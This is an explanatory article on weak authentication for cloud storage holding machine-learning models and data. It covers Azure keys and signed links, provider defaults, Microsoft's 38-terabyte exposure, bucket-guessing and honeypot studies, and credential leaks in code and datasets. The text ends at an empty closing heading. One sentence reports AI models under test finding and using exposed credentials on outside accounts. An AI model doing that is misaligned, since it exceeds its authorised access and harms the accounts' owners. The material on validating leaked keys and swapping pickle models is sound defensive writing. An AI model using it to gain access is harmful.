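# Weak authentication on cloud storage that holds machine-learning models and data

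## What machine-learning systems keep in cloud storage, and who can reach it

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model handles the training examples well. Organisations that build these systems commonly keep the data, the weights and most of the intermediate files in object storage, a type of cloud service that stores files as named objects and delivers them over the internet. The best-known services are Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage.

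Anyone who wants a file sends a request, usually with a credential such as a password, key, token or signed link. Authentication is weak when the credential proves little about who is asking, as when the same key has worked for years and sits in several people's code, or when the owner has opened the files to anyone. A stranger who gets in can copy the model and, with write permission, change what it does. In an October 2025 account of attacks on Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft calls the service a high-value target and lists AI checkpoints, model files and training datasets among its contents.

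### One model, from raw data to deployment

A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant to answer policyholders' questions about their cover. It starts with old letters and call transcripts. Staff clean these, remove names and pair each question with a good answer. The raw files, which still contain the names, often stay in storage next to the cleaned dataset long after anyone needs them.

The insurer's data scientists write their code in notebooks, documents that mix code, its output and comments. They move the parts that work into pipeline scripts, which clean data and start training runs automatically. Notebooks and scripts end up in storage too. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for building models, keeps notebooks in a storage account and saves a snapshot of the scripts with every training run, according to Microsoft's *What is an Azure Machine Learning workspace?* Notebooks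 may contain rows of customer data in their output and passwords in their code.

Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Rented machines restart now and then, and Google Cloud warns that its training service then reruns the code from the start. For jobs longer than about four hours, Google recommends saving progress to storage at least every four hours and having the code check there for a saved state each time it starts. A job set up this way resumes from whatever it finds in its checkpoint folder.

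Training code has to export the finished model before training ends, because the developer then loses access to the machines. SageMaker, the machine-learning platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), uploads the model to AWS's S3 storage service as compressed files. The AWS documentation page *ModelArtifacts* lists the typical contents: the trained parameters, a definition of how to compute answers from them, and other metadata. Many teams also keep a model registry, a catalogue of the versions they consider fit for use.

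At deployment, a serving machine loads the weights and starts answering users. The insurer's assistant also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant policy documents from a store for each question and passes both to the model. These documents stay in use as long as the assistant runs, and editing one can change the answers without retraining. The system also keeps user logs of questions and answers, which engineers use to trace faults and sometimes to train the next version.

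### Objects, buckets and accounts

An object is a file together with its name and some descriptive data, and a bucket is a named collection of objects. At Amazon and Google, buckets sit directly in the customer's account or project. Azure calls a bucket a container and adds a layer above it, the storage account, which has its own keys and settings and can hold any number of containers. Every object's address in Azure includes the storage account's name, as Microsoft's *Discover Azure Blob storage resource types* explains. The address follows a fixed pattern and offers little protection by itself. The check on each request keeps strangers out, along with any limits the owner has set on which networks may connect.

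That check combines authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorisation, which determines what they may do. In the method Microsoft recommends for Azure, a person or program first proves its identity to Entra ID, the company's sign-in service, and receives a token. It sends the token with its request, and the storage service checks which roles the identity holds. If none of them permits the request, the service refuses it, even though the token is valid. If anonymous access is enabled for a bucket, anyone can read it without a token.

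A role also has a scope, which an Azure administrator can set to a single container, a storage account, or one of the larger groupings above it. A role assigned at a higher level applies to everything below. Someone with read access to a whole subscription, the unit in which Azure bills its customers, can therefore read every container in every storage account there, including any created later.

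### Managing the storage and using the files

Cloud providers separate requests that manage a resource from requests that use it. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a customer who creates a storage account through the control plane, then reads and writes files in it through the data plane. The two kinds of request go to different addresses, so the files remain available even when the management service is down. Protections on one plane may not apply to the other. For example, a lock that stops people from deleting a database does not stop them from deleting the data inside it with a query.

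An Azure administrator with the Owner or Contributor role can read the files in a storage account, even though neither role gives access to file contents through Entra ID. Both roles include the right to list the account keys, which are long-lived secrets that open everything in the account, so the administrator can fetch a key and read the files with it. Reading files through Entra ID requires a separate data role, which Microsoft notes that even the person who creates the account has to assign to themselves.

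Azure's web portal can use a storage account's key without the administrator noticing. When a user opens a container in the portal, it first checks whether the user may list the account keys. If so, it uses the account key to fetch the data.

The right to list keys is also more widespread than the role names suggest. Microsoft includes it in Virtual Machine Contributor, a role meant for managing virtual machines but not the storage behind them. The Reader role lacks it. A User Access Administrator can obtain it, because holders of that role can assign any permission to anyone, including themselves. A company that wants to know who can copy its models has to count everyone who can list keys or obtain that right, as well as everyone who holds a data role. It can block access through account keys by setting its storage accounts to refuse them, but a storage account accepts them until someone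 explicitly turns them off, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*.

### Reading, writing and deleting

Authorisation can treat reading, writing and deleting a file as separate permissions. For example, the sample policy in AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* lists getting, putting and deleting objects as separate actions on two named buckets. The distinction matters because each permission allows a different kind of damage.

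Reading a file doesn't change it, so the owner may never notice that someone has copied it. Issuing a new key stops further copying but doesn't recover copies already made. Brett Hawkins works for IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems at their request to find weaknesses. His paper *Becoming the trainer* describes how he copied a model out of SageMaker with only read-only rights to S3 and SageMaker.

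Write access lets an intruder add new files and replace existing ones. An intruder who can write to the insurer's datasets can influence what the next model learns. With write access to the weights, the intruder can replace the model itself, and some model formats, such as pickle, can run code on the machine that loads the file. When Hawkins replaced a SageMaker model with an altered one, the attack required read and write access to S3 but still only read-only rights to SageMaker, because the model was stored as a file in an S3 bucket.

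Deleting files causes the most visible harm. The assistant stops working, or weeks of paid computing time are lost, but a good backup repairs most of the damage. Removing permission to delete does not fully prevent this harm. Someone with write permission may still overwrite files with empty content, a tactic Microsoft lists next to mass deletion, and the originals are then lost unless the storage keeps earlier versions.

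The lesser permission to list a bucket's contents reveals file names and shows an intruder where to look. The standard SageMaker policy limits reading and writing mostly to buckets and objects with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in their names, but a role with this policy can list the contents of any bucket.

### Who chooses the settings

Cloud providers split security work with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. The provider looks after the buildings, machines and storage software, and the customer decides who gets which access rights. On Azure, for example, Microsoft encrypts every stored object, and customers cannot turn this off. But the service decrypts a file for any request it accepts, so this encryption does not hinder someone who has a working access key.

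The provider chooses the default settings, but they take effect in the customer's account, and the customer may never look at them. This matters a good deal in machine learning because managed platforms set up storage for the user.

On Azure, creating a machine-learning workspace also creates a storage account, unless the customer supplies one. The workspace holds no data itself. Microsoft's *Identify Azure Machine Learning resources* describes four ready-made connections to that account, including one for job logs, one for notebooks and one for uploaded data. *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, a 2023 conference talk by the security researcher Nitesh Surana, shows notebooks, datasets, models, scripts, logs and snapshots together in a single storage account. By default the workspace reaches this account with a shared key, and Microsoft acknowledges that anyone who has the key and can connect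 to the account can access the data. If the customer switches to Entra ID, the platform instead uses a managed identity, which lets a service get short-lived tokens from Azure without storing a key.

Doing without a stored key solves only part of the problem, as Amazon's defaults showed. SageMaker jobs run under a role, Amazon's counterpart to the managed identity. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, an analysis from May 2025, found that SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write every S3 bucket in the customer's account. Other AWS services keep scripts and templates in S3, so Aqua's researchers could use a malicious model loaded in SageMaker to tamper with jobs in a separate data-processing service. AWS replied that its services were operating as expected, but it narrowed the default role. It also emailed affected customers telling them to restrict their existing roles,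 which the new default did not change. Aqua found a similar role, with full S3 access, in the source code of Ray, a popular open-source framework for running machine-learning work across many machines. Ray's maintainers had not replied when the analysis appeared.

Google's platform, renamed from Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, also gives training jobs broad access by default. A training job can reach any bucket in the same project, and those buckets appear as ordinary folders on the training machine. Any code that runs there, including a downloaded library, can open the files as if they were local. A deployed model runs under a separate identity, and Google Cloud tells customers to rely on that identity only for reading the model's own files.

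Customers can replace either default with an identity of their own that has fewer rights. But Google Cloud allows only 20 such identities per project, region and service, and batch jobs that run a model over many records at once still use the platform's identity to reach storage.

### An example layout

Suppose the insurer sets up its storage with some care, using two buckets. The data bucket holds the raw and cleaned datasets, notebooks, pipeline scripts, retrieval documents and user logs. The model bucket holds the checkpoints and final weights. The insurer creates one identity for training jobs and another for the serving machines that respond to policyholders. It gives each identity only the rights its task needs, a principle known as least privilege.

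| Identity | Data bucket | Model bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reads datasets and pipeline scripts | Reads and writes checkpoints, writes final weights |
| Serving | Reads retrieval documents, writes user logs | Reads final weights |

Neither the training identity nor the serving identity may delete files or manage the storage. An intruder who takes over a serving machine, the part of the system most exposed to the public, can copy the model but cannot replace it. The intruder can also write false entries to the user logs, which is a problem if the insurer trains its next model on them. An intruder who takes over the training identity is more dangerous, because that identity can overwrite the weights that every serving machine loads.

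Some of these rights cover only part of a bucket, which takes extra work to set up. On Azure, an ordinary role assignment applies to a whole container, so the insurer would have to add conditions to the serving identity's role or move the retrieval documents and logs into their own containers.

The table also leaves out data scientists, who need to edit the notebooks and scripts, and administrators, who need to manage the buckets. If the insurer uses Azure, keeps both containers in one storage account and leaves account keys switched on, every administrator who can list the keys has all three powers over both containers, and so does anyone who finds a copy of a key.

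## How storage checks a request, and what makes a credential weak

Azure generates two 512-bit account keys for each new storage account. Each key has about 10^154 possible values, so nobody will guess one, but Microsoft recommends that customers stop their storage accounts from accepting these keys. A key can still be weak because of how long it works, how much it gives access to, where copies of it end up, and whether anyone can tell who used it.

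A storage service can accept a request because the owner has made the files public, or because the sender has an account key, a signed link, a key that belongs to a particular user or program, or a short-lived token.

### Anonymous requests

A request to Azure storage normally includes an authorisation header, a line of text that proves the sender's right to make the request. Azure treats a request without this header as anonymous, according to Microsoft's *Authorize with Shared Key*. Such a request succeeds only if the owner has made the file public or the address is a signed link.

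Strangers can read an Azure container only if the owner has allowed anonymous access for the storage account and made that container public. Access lasts until someone changes either setting. Visitors don't use a credential, so there is none to steal or revoke, and the log can't link a request to a user account. At best it contains the visitor's IP address and the file they requested.

Often there is no log either. Azure's storage logs are off by default (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025, *Cloud forensics*), and Microsoft charges for collecting and keeping them. Amazon and Google also don't log individual file reads until the customer turns this on. The discussion of logs below applies only to customers who have turned them on.

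### Requests signed with an account key

A program that uses an account key doesn't send the key itself. It lists the details of its request in a fixed order, including the action, the file's address and the time. It then combines this text with the key using HMAC-SHA256, a standard formula that produces a short code called a signature:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, request details)

Azure has the same key, so it repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the two signatures match. Changing any of the details, such as turning a read into a delete, makes the signature wrong. Azure also rejects requests more than 15 minutes old, which leaves an eavesdropper little time to reuse a recorded one.

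The method is sound, but it proves only that the sender has the key. Every program and person shares the same two keys, so Azure cannot tell the insurer's training job from a former employee. According to Microsoft, the log entry for such a request includes which of the two keys the sender used, a fingerprint of that key and an IP address, but no user name.

Account keys have no expiry date. To cancel one, the owner generates a replacement, and every program that still uses the old key stops working. Each account has a second key so that programs can switch to it while the owner replaces the first. Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* warns that this only works if all programs use the same key at any one time. Customers can set an expiry policy for their keys, but the policy only displays a reminder, and the old key continues to work.

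### Signed links

A signed link lets an owner share files without handing over a key. Azure calls such a link a shared access signature, or SAS. It consists of a storage address, the terms of access and a signature over those terms. Anyone with the link can read the terms, but editing the expiry date makes the signature invalid. For each request, Azure recalculates the signature and checks that the terms allow the request. The recipient usually doesn't have to sign in, so a forwarded copy of the link works too.

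An account SAS can cover a whole storage account, while a service SAS covers something within a single storage service, such as one container or file. The owner signs both with an account key. A signed-in person or program signs a user delegation SAS with a temporary key, which Azure issues for seven days at most. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* states that the recipient gets only the permissions that appear in the link and that the signer also has.

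Azure keeps no list of links signed with an account key, because the signing happens on the user's own computer. Administrators therefore can't know how many are in circulation, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a 2023 report by the cloud-security company Wiz. Such a link first appears in the logs when someone uses it. Investigators can then use a fingerprint of its signature to follow it from one IP address to another. A user delegation SAS leaves a trace before it is used, because the signer must first request the temporary key from Azure, which logs who asked.

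Investigators still have to read these logs with care, because a single session can appear under two authentication methods. Azed and colleagues show that Azure Storage Explorer, a desktop program for browsing files, may list a container with the account key and then switch to a SAS for the transfers.

Cancelling a single link can be difficult. The only way to cancel an account SAS is to replace the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with that key. A service SAS can refer to a stored access policy, a set of terms that the owner keeps on the server and can change later. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* notes that account SAS and user delegation SAS links don't support these policies. To cancel a user delegation SAS, the owner can revoke the temporary keys or remove the signer's role. Azure caches both, so the link may keep working briefly.

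Amazon and Google offer signed URLs that work similarly. A signed URL usually permits one action on one file, and under both companies' current signing methods it lasts at most seven days. Neither company offers an equivalent of the account SAS.

### Keys that belong to a user or program

Each Amazon access key belongs to an individual user and consists of a public identifier and a secret. The program sends the identifier with its request and signs the request with a key derived from the secret, again using HMAC-SHA256, as described in AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header*. Amazon looks up the user, checks the signature and then checks what that user may do.

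Tying each access key to one user solves some of the problems with Azure's account keys. Logs identify the user, and an administrator can disable one key without affecting anyone else's. But an access key works until somebody disables or deletes it, and its user may have far more rights than the program using the key needs.

Google's version is the service-account key, a file containing a private key for a program's identity. The program uses the file to request access tokens, which typically last an hour, and sends those to the storage service. The file itself has no expiry date by default, so a thief who copies it can keep requesting new tokens until the owner deletes the key. The log records the thief's requests under the same identity as the program's own.

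### Short-lived tokens

A managed identity removes the need for the stored file. A program on a cloud machine requests a token from the provider through an address that only that machine can reach. The provider issues a signed token for the identity that the customer attached to the machine. When the program sends the token with a request, the storage service checks the signature, the expiry time and the identity's permissions. The token lasts from about an hour to a day, depending on the provider and service.

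Someone who steals a token can use it elsewhere until it expires, unless the owner notices and removes the identity's rights. An intruder who controls the machine can also keep requesting new tokens. Managed identities protect well against secrets left in old code, but they do little against an intruder who has hijacked a machine.

Azure's log records who made each request that used a token. For a person, the log entry can include a user name. For a managed identity, it contains an identifier, and the company still has to work out which job was running at the time. This is much easier if each job has its own identity.

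### Five ways a credential can be weak

A credential can be weak in five ways: it can be easy to guess, last too long, grant too much access, be easily exposed, or be hard to trace. Azure's account key is weak in the last four ways, but it is practically impossible to guess. A computer trying a trillion keys a second would need around 10^134 years to try them all.

Suppose a data scientist at the insurer pasted an account key into a notebook in 2023 to start a training run. If nobody has replaced the key by December 2026, anyone who can read the notebook can still use the key to access the account, even if the data scientist has left. That access includes everything the insurer has stored there since.

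Surana's research on Azure Machine Learning shows how much a credential's lifetime matters. He found both the storage account's key and users' sign-in tokens in plain text on the platform's development machines. The tokens lasted 90 minutes on average. An intruder who copied both and tried them a week later could have used the key but not the tokens.

An account key isn't limited to the task it is used for. The insurer's training script needs to read one dataset, but its key also opens the raw call transcripts and the finished weights. The key can also sign new links, so an intruder who has it for five minutes can create a link that works for years unless someone replaces the key. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers already do this to keep their access.

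A key's exposure depends on where copies of it are stored. Keys in notebooks and scripts can leak because people share those files. A key can also leak without any mistake by the customer. Surana found that Azure Machine Learning had written the account key into two system logs. After Microsoft fixed this, he found the key again in the configuration files of two Microsoft management programs.

Developers often share logs to get help with a fault. Surana found a GitHub discussion of an older Azure service in which someone had asked for logs from one of the same folders. Microsoft has since fixed these problems, and Surana confirmed that the key no longer appeared in any file on the machines.

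Poor traceability makes the other weaknesses harder to correct. If the log contains only a fingerprint of the key, the insurer can see that someone downloaded the weights, but not which of its staff or programs leaked the key. It also lacks a reliable list of the programs that would stop working if it replaced the key, so it has good reason to delay.

Some weaknesses do not matter in certain cases. For example, a link to a public dataset can reasonably last for years and be shared with many people if it allows only reading and covers only files that are already public.

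### A dangerous link and a safer one

Suppose the insurer wants an outside contractor to test its model, and an employee needs to send the contractor the weights. The table compares two links the employee could create, first an account SAS and then a user delegation SAS. The table's values are invented, and it omits a few technical fields, mainly the dates and version of the temporary key.

| Field | What it controls | Dangerous link | Safer link |
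|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Where the link points | The storage account | One file, `assistant-v3` |
| `sv` | Version of the signing rules | `2022-11-02` | `2022-11-02` |
| `ss`, `srt` | Services and levels covered | `b`, `sco`: every container and file in Blob Storage | Not used |
| `sr` | Type of resource covered | Not used | `b`: a single file |
| `sp` | Permitted actions | `rwdl`: read, write, delete, list | `r`: read |
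| `st` | Start time | Missing, so valid at once | `2026-12-07T09:00:00Z` |
| `se` | Expiry time | `2051-12-07T09:00:00Z` | `2026-12-07T10:00:00Z` |
| `sip` | Permitted IP addresses | Missing, so any address | `203.0.113.20` |
| `spr` | Connection type | `https,http`: encryption optional | `https`: encryption required |
| `skoid` | Identity behind the signature | Not used | The employee's identifier |
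| `sig` | Signature | Made with the account key | Made with a temporary key |

The two signatures are equally hard to forge. But if the contractor's mailbox leaks a year later, a stranger can use the dangerous link to replace the model or copy policyholders' transcripts, while the safer link no longer works. The dangerous link is easy to make. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* lists the start time and IP restriction as optional, and a link that omits the connection type allows unencrypted requests.

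The safer link's one-hour lifetime may be too short for a very large model that the contractor downloads in pieces. The IP restriction also fails if the contractor works on an Azure machine in the same region as the storage, because those requests arrive from a private address. In that case, Microsoft advises leaving out the IP field and restricting access through network settings.

The owner of an Azure storage account can limit how long links to it stay valid. By default, Azure only produces warnings and log entries for links that exceed the limit, and still accepts them. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes a stricter setting that makes Azure refuse them.

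Microsoft has also added ways to restrict user delegation links. Since April 2026, a link can cover a single folder-like part of a container (despindola, 2026, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*). Previously, the usual choice was between one file and the whole container. In February 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a link that works only for one named person or program (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). The recipient has to sign in to use it, so a forwarded copy won't work for anyone else.

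### Default passwords and missing logins

Guessable credentials are still a problem in tools that teams install and run themselves. Many teams track their experiments and models with a web application that has its own credential for the storage behind it. Someone who gets into the application can fetch files through it without a storage key. The storage log records only the application's requests, which look like normal use.

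ClearML is an open-source application of this kind. In February 2024 the AI-security company HiddenLayer examined 179 ClearML servers it had found on the public internet. Of those it could reach, 19% (at most 34 servers) had no login for user accounts (*Credentials Stored in Plaintext in MongoDB Instance*, 2024). Others had a login but let anyone register. ClearML warned in its documentation that a secure installation required extra steps, which these owners had evidently not taken. The count is nearly three years old and covers one product, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now across such tools.

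The problem extended beyond ClearML. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* covers research by Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, who found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, including some that belonged to large technology companies.

In releases up to 2025, MLflow, another widely used tracking application, required no login unless the operator enabled one. Enabling it created an administrator account with a password printed in the public documentation. By default the server accepted connections only from its own machine, so strangers could not get in unless the operator opened it to a network. But operators run such a server mainly to share results with colleagues, which requires opening it to some network.

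MinIO is storage software that organisations run on their own machines and that works with programs written for Amazon S3. In releases up to 2025, if an operator set no administrator login, MinIO displayed a warning and used a default login whose user name and password were the same publicly documented word. Anyone who could connect to a server with this default login could read, replace or delete every file on it.

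### Cloud defaults in 2026

Cloud providers have tightened their defaults for anonymous access. Azure containers were already private by default, but owners could make them public without first changing a setting on the storage account. In new accounts, they must now change that setting first. The change took effect in September 2023 for accounts created in the web portal and in November 2023 for others (Chakraborti, 2023, *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*). Existing accounts kept their settings. Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023. New Google buckets are private, but an owner with the right permissions can make them public unless the organisation has a policy against it.

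Long-lived keys have changed less. Azure still accepts account keys by default. According to Microsoft's reference documentation, a new account has no value for the key-access setting, and Azure treats a missing value as permission. Azed and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe key access as off by default, but the reference documentation is more specific and is the better guide here. A customer who turns off account keys also disables the links signed with them.

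Amazon still issues access keys without an expiry date. Google blocks the creation of service-account keys in organisations created since May 2024, unless an administrator lifts the restriction. Older organisations have to set up this restriction themselves.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure

Microsoft left a link very similar to the dangerous one in the table public for years. Its AI researchers had published image-recognition models in a GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer. The instructions included a SAS link for downloading the models from an Azure storage account.

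The researchers' first link, posted in July 2020, expired on 5 October 2021. The next day, they replaced it with one valid until October 2051. The timing suggests that the first link stopped working and somebody wanted to avoid renewing it again.

Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed storage. The link was an account SAS that covered the whole storage account instead of just the published models. The account also contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

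The link also gave full control, so a stranger could have read, replaced or deleted files. Wiz concluded that, because the models were in the pickle format, an attacker could have added malicious code to every model in the account and infected people who trusted Microsoft's repository. Anyone who checked the account's settings would have thought it was private, because a SAS link works even when anonymous access is turned off.

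Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Both companies published their accounts on 18 September. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link had exposed the backups and Teams messages, but said it had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. In its post, Microsoft called the link overly permissive but didn't discuss whether models could have been altered. Neither company reported any sign that an attacker had used the link, though Shir Tamari of Wiz told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited it.

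Microsoft regularly scans its public repositories for secrets, and the scanner had flagged this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed the cause of that error. It also extended the checks that GitHub runs on public code, so that they now look for Azure links with excessive permissions or very late expiry dates.

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about the cause. Microsoft said that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability, and that customers should create and handle links properly and limit their lifetime to an hour or less. Wiz blamed the design as well, because Azure set no upper limit on a link's lifetime and gave administrators no way to list existing links. Wiz advised against using an account SAS to share anything outside an organisation.

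Azure worked as designed, as Microsoft says, because it enforced exactly the terms in the link. Wiz's criticism explains why the mistake could last so long. If the researchers had kept the public models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends, the same link would have exposed no private data, although strangers could still have altered the models. Azure's stricter expiry setting would now block a 30-year link, but only on accounts where the owner has enabled it.

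## How exposed storage and working keys are found

Wiz found Microsoft's 30-year link in a public code repository, where anyone else could have found it. People who search for exposed storage, whether to report it or to steal from it, can look for a bucket that its owner has opened to everyone, which they can access with only its name. They can also look for a working credential, which may open private buckets as well.

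### Guessing a bucket's name

Cloud providers don't publish lists of their customers' buckets, so a stranger has to try one name at a time. The storage service's reply shows whether a bucket with that name exists and whether it is open. Amazon, Google and Alibaba allow roughly 10^101 different names, too many to try them all, but many of the names in use are predictable because people tend to choose ones that they and their colleagues will recognise.

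In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) measured how predictable the names of storage buckets are. They collected 532,284 names of real buckets, mainly from records of internet address lookups but also from search results and public code. About 60% of the names contained at least one known word, such as an English word or a technical term. Five patterns, such as a known word followed by a random string, covered 60% of the names.

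People choose bucket names much as they choose passwords, so the researchers trained five password-guessing methods on the bucket names they had collected. The best method's success rate leveled off at about one correct guess in 40. Together, the five methods found 599,016 buckets, of which 39,846 were open to the public.

An earlier scanner had found mostly bucket names of three or four characters, but 98% of the bucket names in the address records and search results were longer. Buckets with sensitive files or unsafe permissions tended to have more complicated names, so the scanner's results had made cloud storage look safer than it was.

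Cable and colleagues combined all their sources into a list of 2.1 million buckets, about 173,000 of which let anyone list their files. Many owners allow this on purpose, for example to serve the images on a website or to share a public dataset. To estimate how many had made a mistake, the researchers checked the file names for about 60 patterns typical of sensitive files, such as private keys and database backups. They found matches in 10.6% of the public buckets. But they didn't open the files, so some of the "private keys" may have been dummies, and the check would have missed customer records with innocuous names. The figure also doesn't show how many buckets held models.

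Strangers had used open write access to leave warning messages in 4,769 of the public buckets. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files afterwards, apparently without seeing the warning.

These numbers are from before Amazon began blocking public access to new buckets by default in 2023, so they are a poor guide to buckets created since. They also exclude Azure, where a stranger has to know the names of both the storage account and the container.

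### What visitors do with an open bucket

In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) set up decoy buckets on Amazon S3 and recorded who accessed them and what they did. Their first experiment ran for six months from February 2022 and used 112 buckets. Each contained the same nine files, including a fake client list, fake email archives and a private login key. Any visitor could read these files and upload others, but could not delete the originals. The researchers logged attempts to delete them.

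The buckets differed only in their names. Some names combined the name of a company, university or government body with an ordinary word. Others were random, and the researchers leaked half of the random ones, for example by posting them on GitHub and Twitter.

| Type of name | Average number of IP addresses that visited each bucket |
|---|---|
| Company | 195 |
| University | 134 |
| Government body | 100 |
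| Cryptocurrency | 28 |
| Random, leaked on purpose | 6 |
| Control group, never published | 1 |

Visitors were evidently looking for particular organisations. Giving a bucket a random name kept most of them away, but this is weak protection because the name appears in every link to the bucket's files and the owner can't revoke it as they could a key.

The first visitor listed a bucket's contents within 40 minutes. The first upload came after 10 days and the first download after 27. Over the six months, more than 700 IP addresses tried to download files and more than 100 uploaded something. Most of the 206 uploaded files were empty, so the visitors may only have been testing whether they could write. But four different malicious files appeared across 16 buckets, including one meant to give an outsider control of a computer. Two uploads contained friendly warnings to the owner. Only one visitor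 tried to delete a planted file, 134 days into the experiment.

A download alone doesn't show whether the visitor is a thief or a researcher who plans to alert the owner, so the second experiment, which began in October 2022, used a lure to distinguish them. The team named 120 buckets after 60 large American companies and left them open for a month. Each bucket contained fake, encrypted financial data and a readable document. The document gave an email address for the owner, along with a user name and password for a server that supposedly held the decryption key. The team ran the server, rejected every login, and changed the password every hour so it could match each attempt to the download it came from.

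Visitors from 182 IP addresses downloaded the document. One emailed the owner and then repeatedly asked for a reward. Eight tried the login details, making more than 3,000 attempts in total. According to the document, the password needed a three-digit number at the end. Three of the eight tried all 1,000 possibilities.

Izhikevich and colleagues class all eight as malicious, because nobody had authorised them to enter that server. One used addresses belonging to a company that tests clients' security, so the eight probably had different motives. Still, the experiment shows that some visitors read what they take and act on it within minutes. The quickest tried the password three minutes after finding the bucket.

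Decoy buckets named after technology companies received the most visitors, and two named after Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, were among the top ten. None of the decoys contained datasets or models, so the study can't show whether intruders look for these in particular. The study does show that owners can't count on the provider to warn them. Across both experiments, AWS alerted the researchers to only four of their 232 open buckets, and at least three of those alerts came after people outside AWS had reported the buckets.

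### Working keys in public code and container images

Anyone can copy public code and search it for keys, which often have a recognisable format. Many of the results have expired or were never real keys. A searcher can find the working ones by using each key to request only its owner's identity from the service it belongs to, which the service returns if the key is live.

In October 2026, SecurityWeek reported that about 500,000 live credentials were exposed on GitHub. Roughly 200,000 of them had appeared after GitHub began blocking uploads of recognisable keys by default. In an older case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched an intruder monitor GitHub for Amazon keys and use them to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense.

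Developers often don't cancel a key after noticing that it has leaked. In autumn 2025, Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searched all of GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-sharing sites, and found about 22,000 working credentials. According to its *Leaked and Still Live*, most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which cancels the key.

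Machine-learning teams also publish their work as apps on model hubs, websites where people share models and try them out in a browser. An app may need a key, or token, to fetch a private model or dataset, and some developers write the key into the app's code. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope and found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200.

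Most of the tokens were in source code, including 2,934 on Hugging Face. The rest were in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers found 357 tokens in images on Hugging Face and 393 in images on Replicate. Developers commonly build one image on top of another, so a token left in one image can spread to others. One of Replicate's own apps contained an access token for the company's Hugging Face account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps.

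Hugging Face tells developers to store keys in a protected setting instead of the code, but some apps that did so then printed the key in their logs. Any user could retrieve the logs of public apps, even though the platform hid the button for viewing them from outsiders. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps with a program that traces where data goes, checked 500 by hand, and confirmed a leak in 94. Many of the false alarms came from apps that printed only part of a key, or printed it only when something went wrong. If the sample was typical, around 176 of the 936 apps leaked a key.

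AI models can now search for exposed credentials without a human. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing had found and used publicly exposed credentials, including those for four accounts on four services during an incident that involved Hugging Face.

### Keys in training datasets

Many public datasets contain copies of public code, which people collect to train models that write programs. If a developer deletes a key from the original code, it remains in the copies. In early 2025, Truffle Security found about 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use as training data.

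Truffle Security then searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files totalling 7.6 petabytes. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. The post is dated 1 June 2026 but refers to news from July, and the order of posts on the company's blog, *The Dig*, also suggests publication in late July.

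Truffle found 3,343 working Amazon keys, about 1.5% of the total. Of these, 907 could list the buckets in their owner's account, 8,676 buckets in all. The company looked at the buckets' names, sizes and settings but did not list or open any files. It confirmed that at least 51.7 terabytes were in buckets whose owners had blocked public access. The block would have stopped a stranger who guessed a bucket's name, but someone with the right key could still have reached the data.

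The number of keys that could have read that data may be higher or lower than 907. Permission to list buckets doesn't include permission to read the files inside, but a key that can't list buckets may still open one whose name the intruder already knows, perhaps from the same piece of code.

The scan also found 8,557 keys for Google service accounts across 3,811 projects, and 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access. A write token can let a stranger change models or datasets that other people download. Truffle didn't test this by making changes, and its count doesn't show how many of the accounts had published anything important.

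Somebody pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's Amazon key into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a public collection of a million chats, and Truffle found about 18 copies of the key.

Many of the other credentials gave access to little of value. Truffle counted 8,594 working database logins, but most of the databases appeared, from their names, to come from tutorials and hobby projects. MongoDB databases were the most common type. Their median size was 2.8 megabytes, about the size of a photograph, though the largest held 618 gigabytes.

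Truffle has a commercial interest in these results and a tie to the platform it examined, as Hugging Face (2024) announced that it would use the company's scanner to check uploaded files. The count of live credentials is still fairly reliable, because keys can be tested and the datasets are public. Claims about what the keys could have exposed need more caution. For example, Ayrey estimates that one credential gave access to personal data on roughly 3.7% of the world's population, but leaves the supporting details for a later article.

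### How long leaked keys keep working

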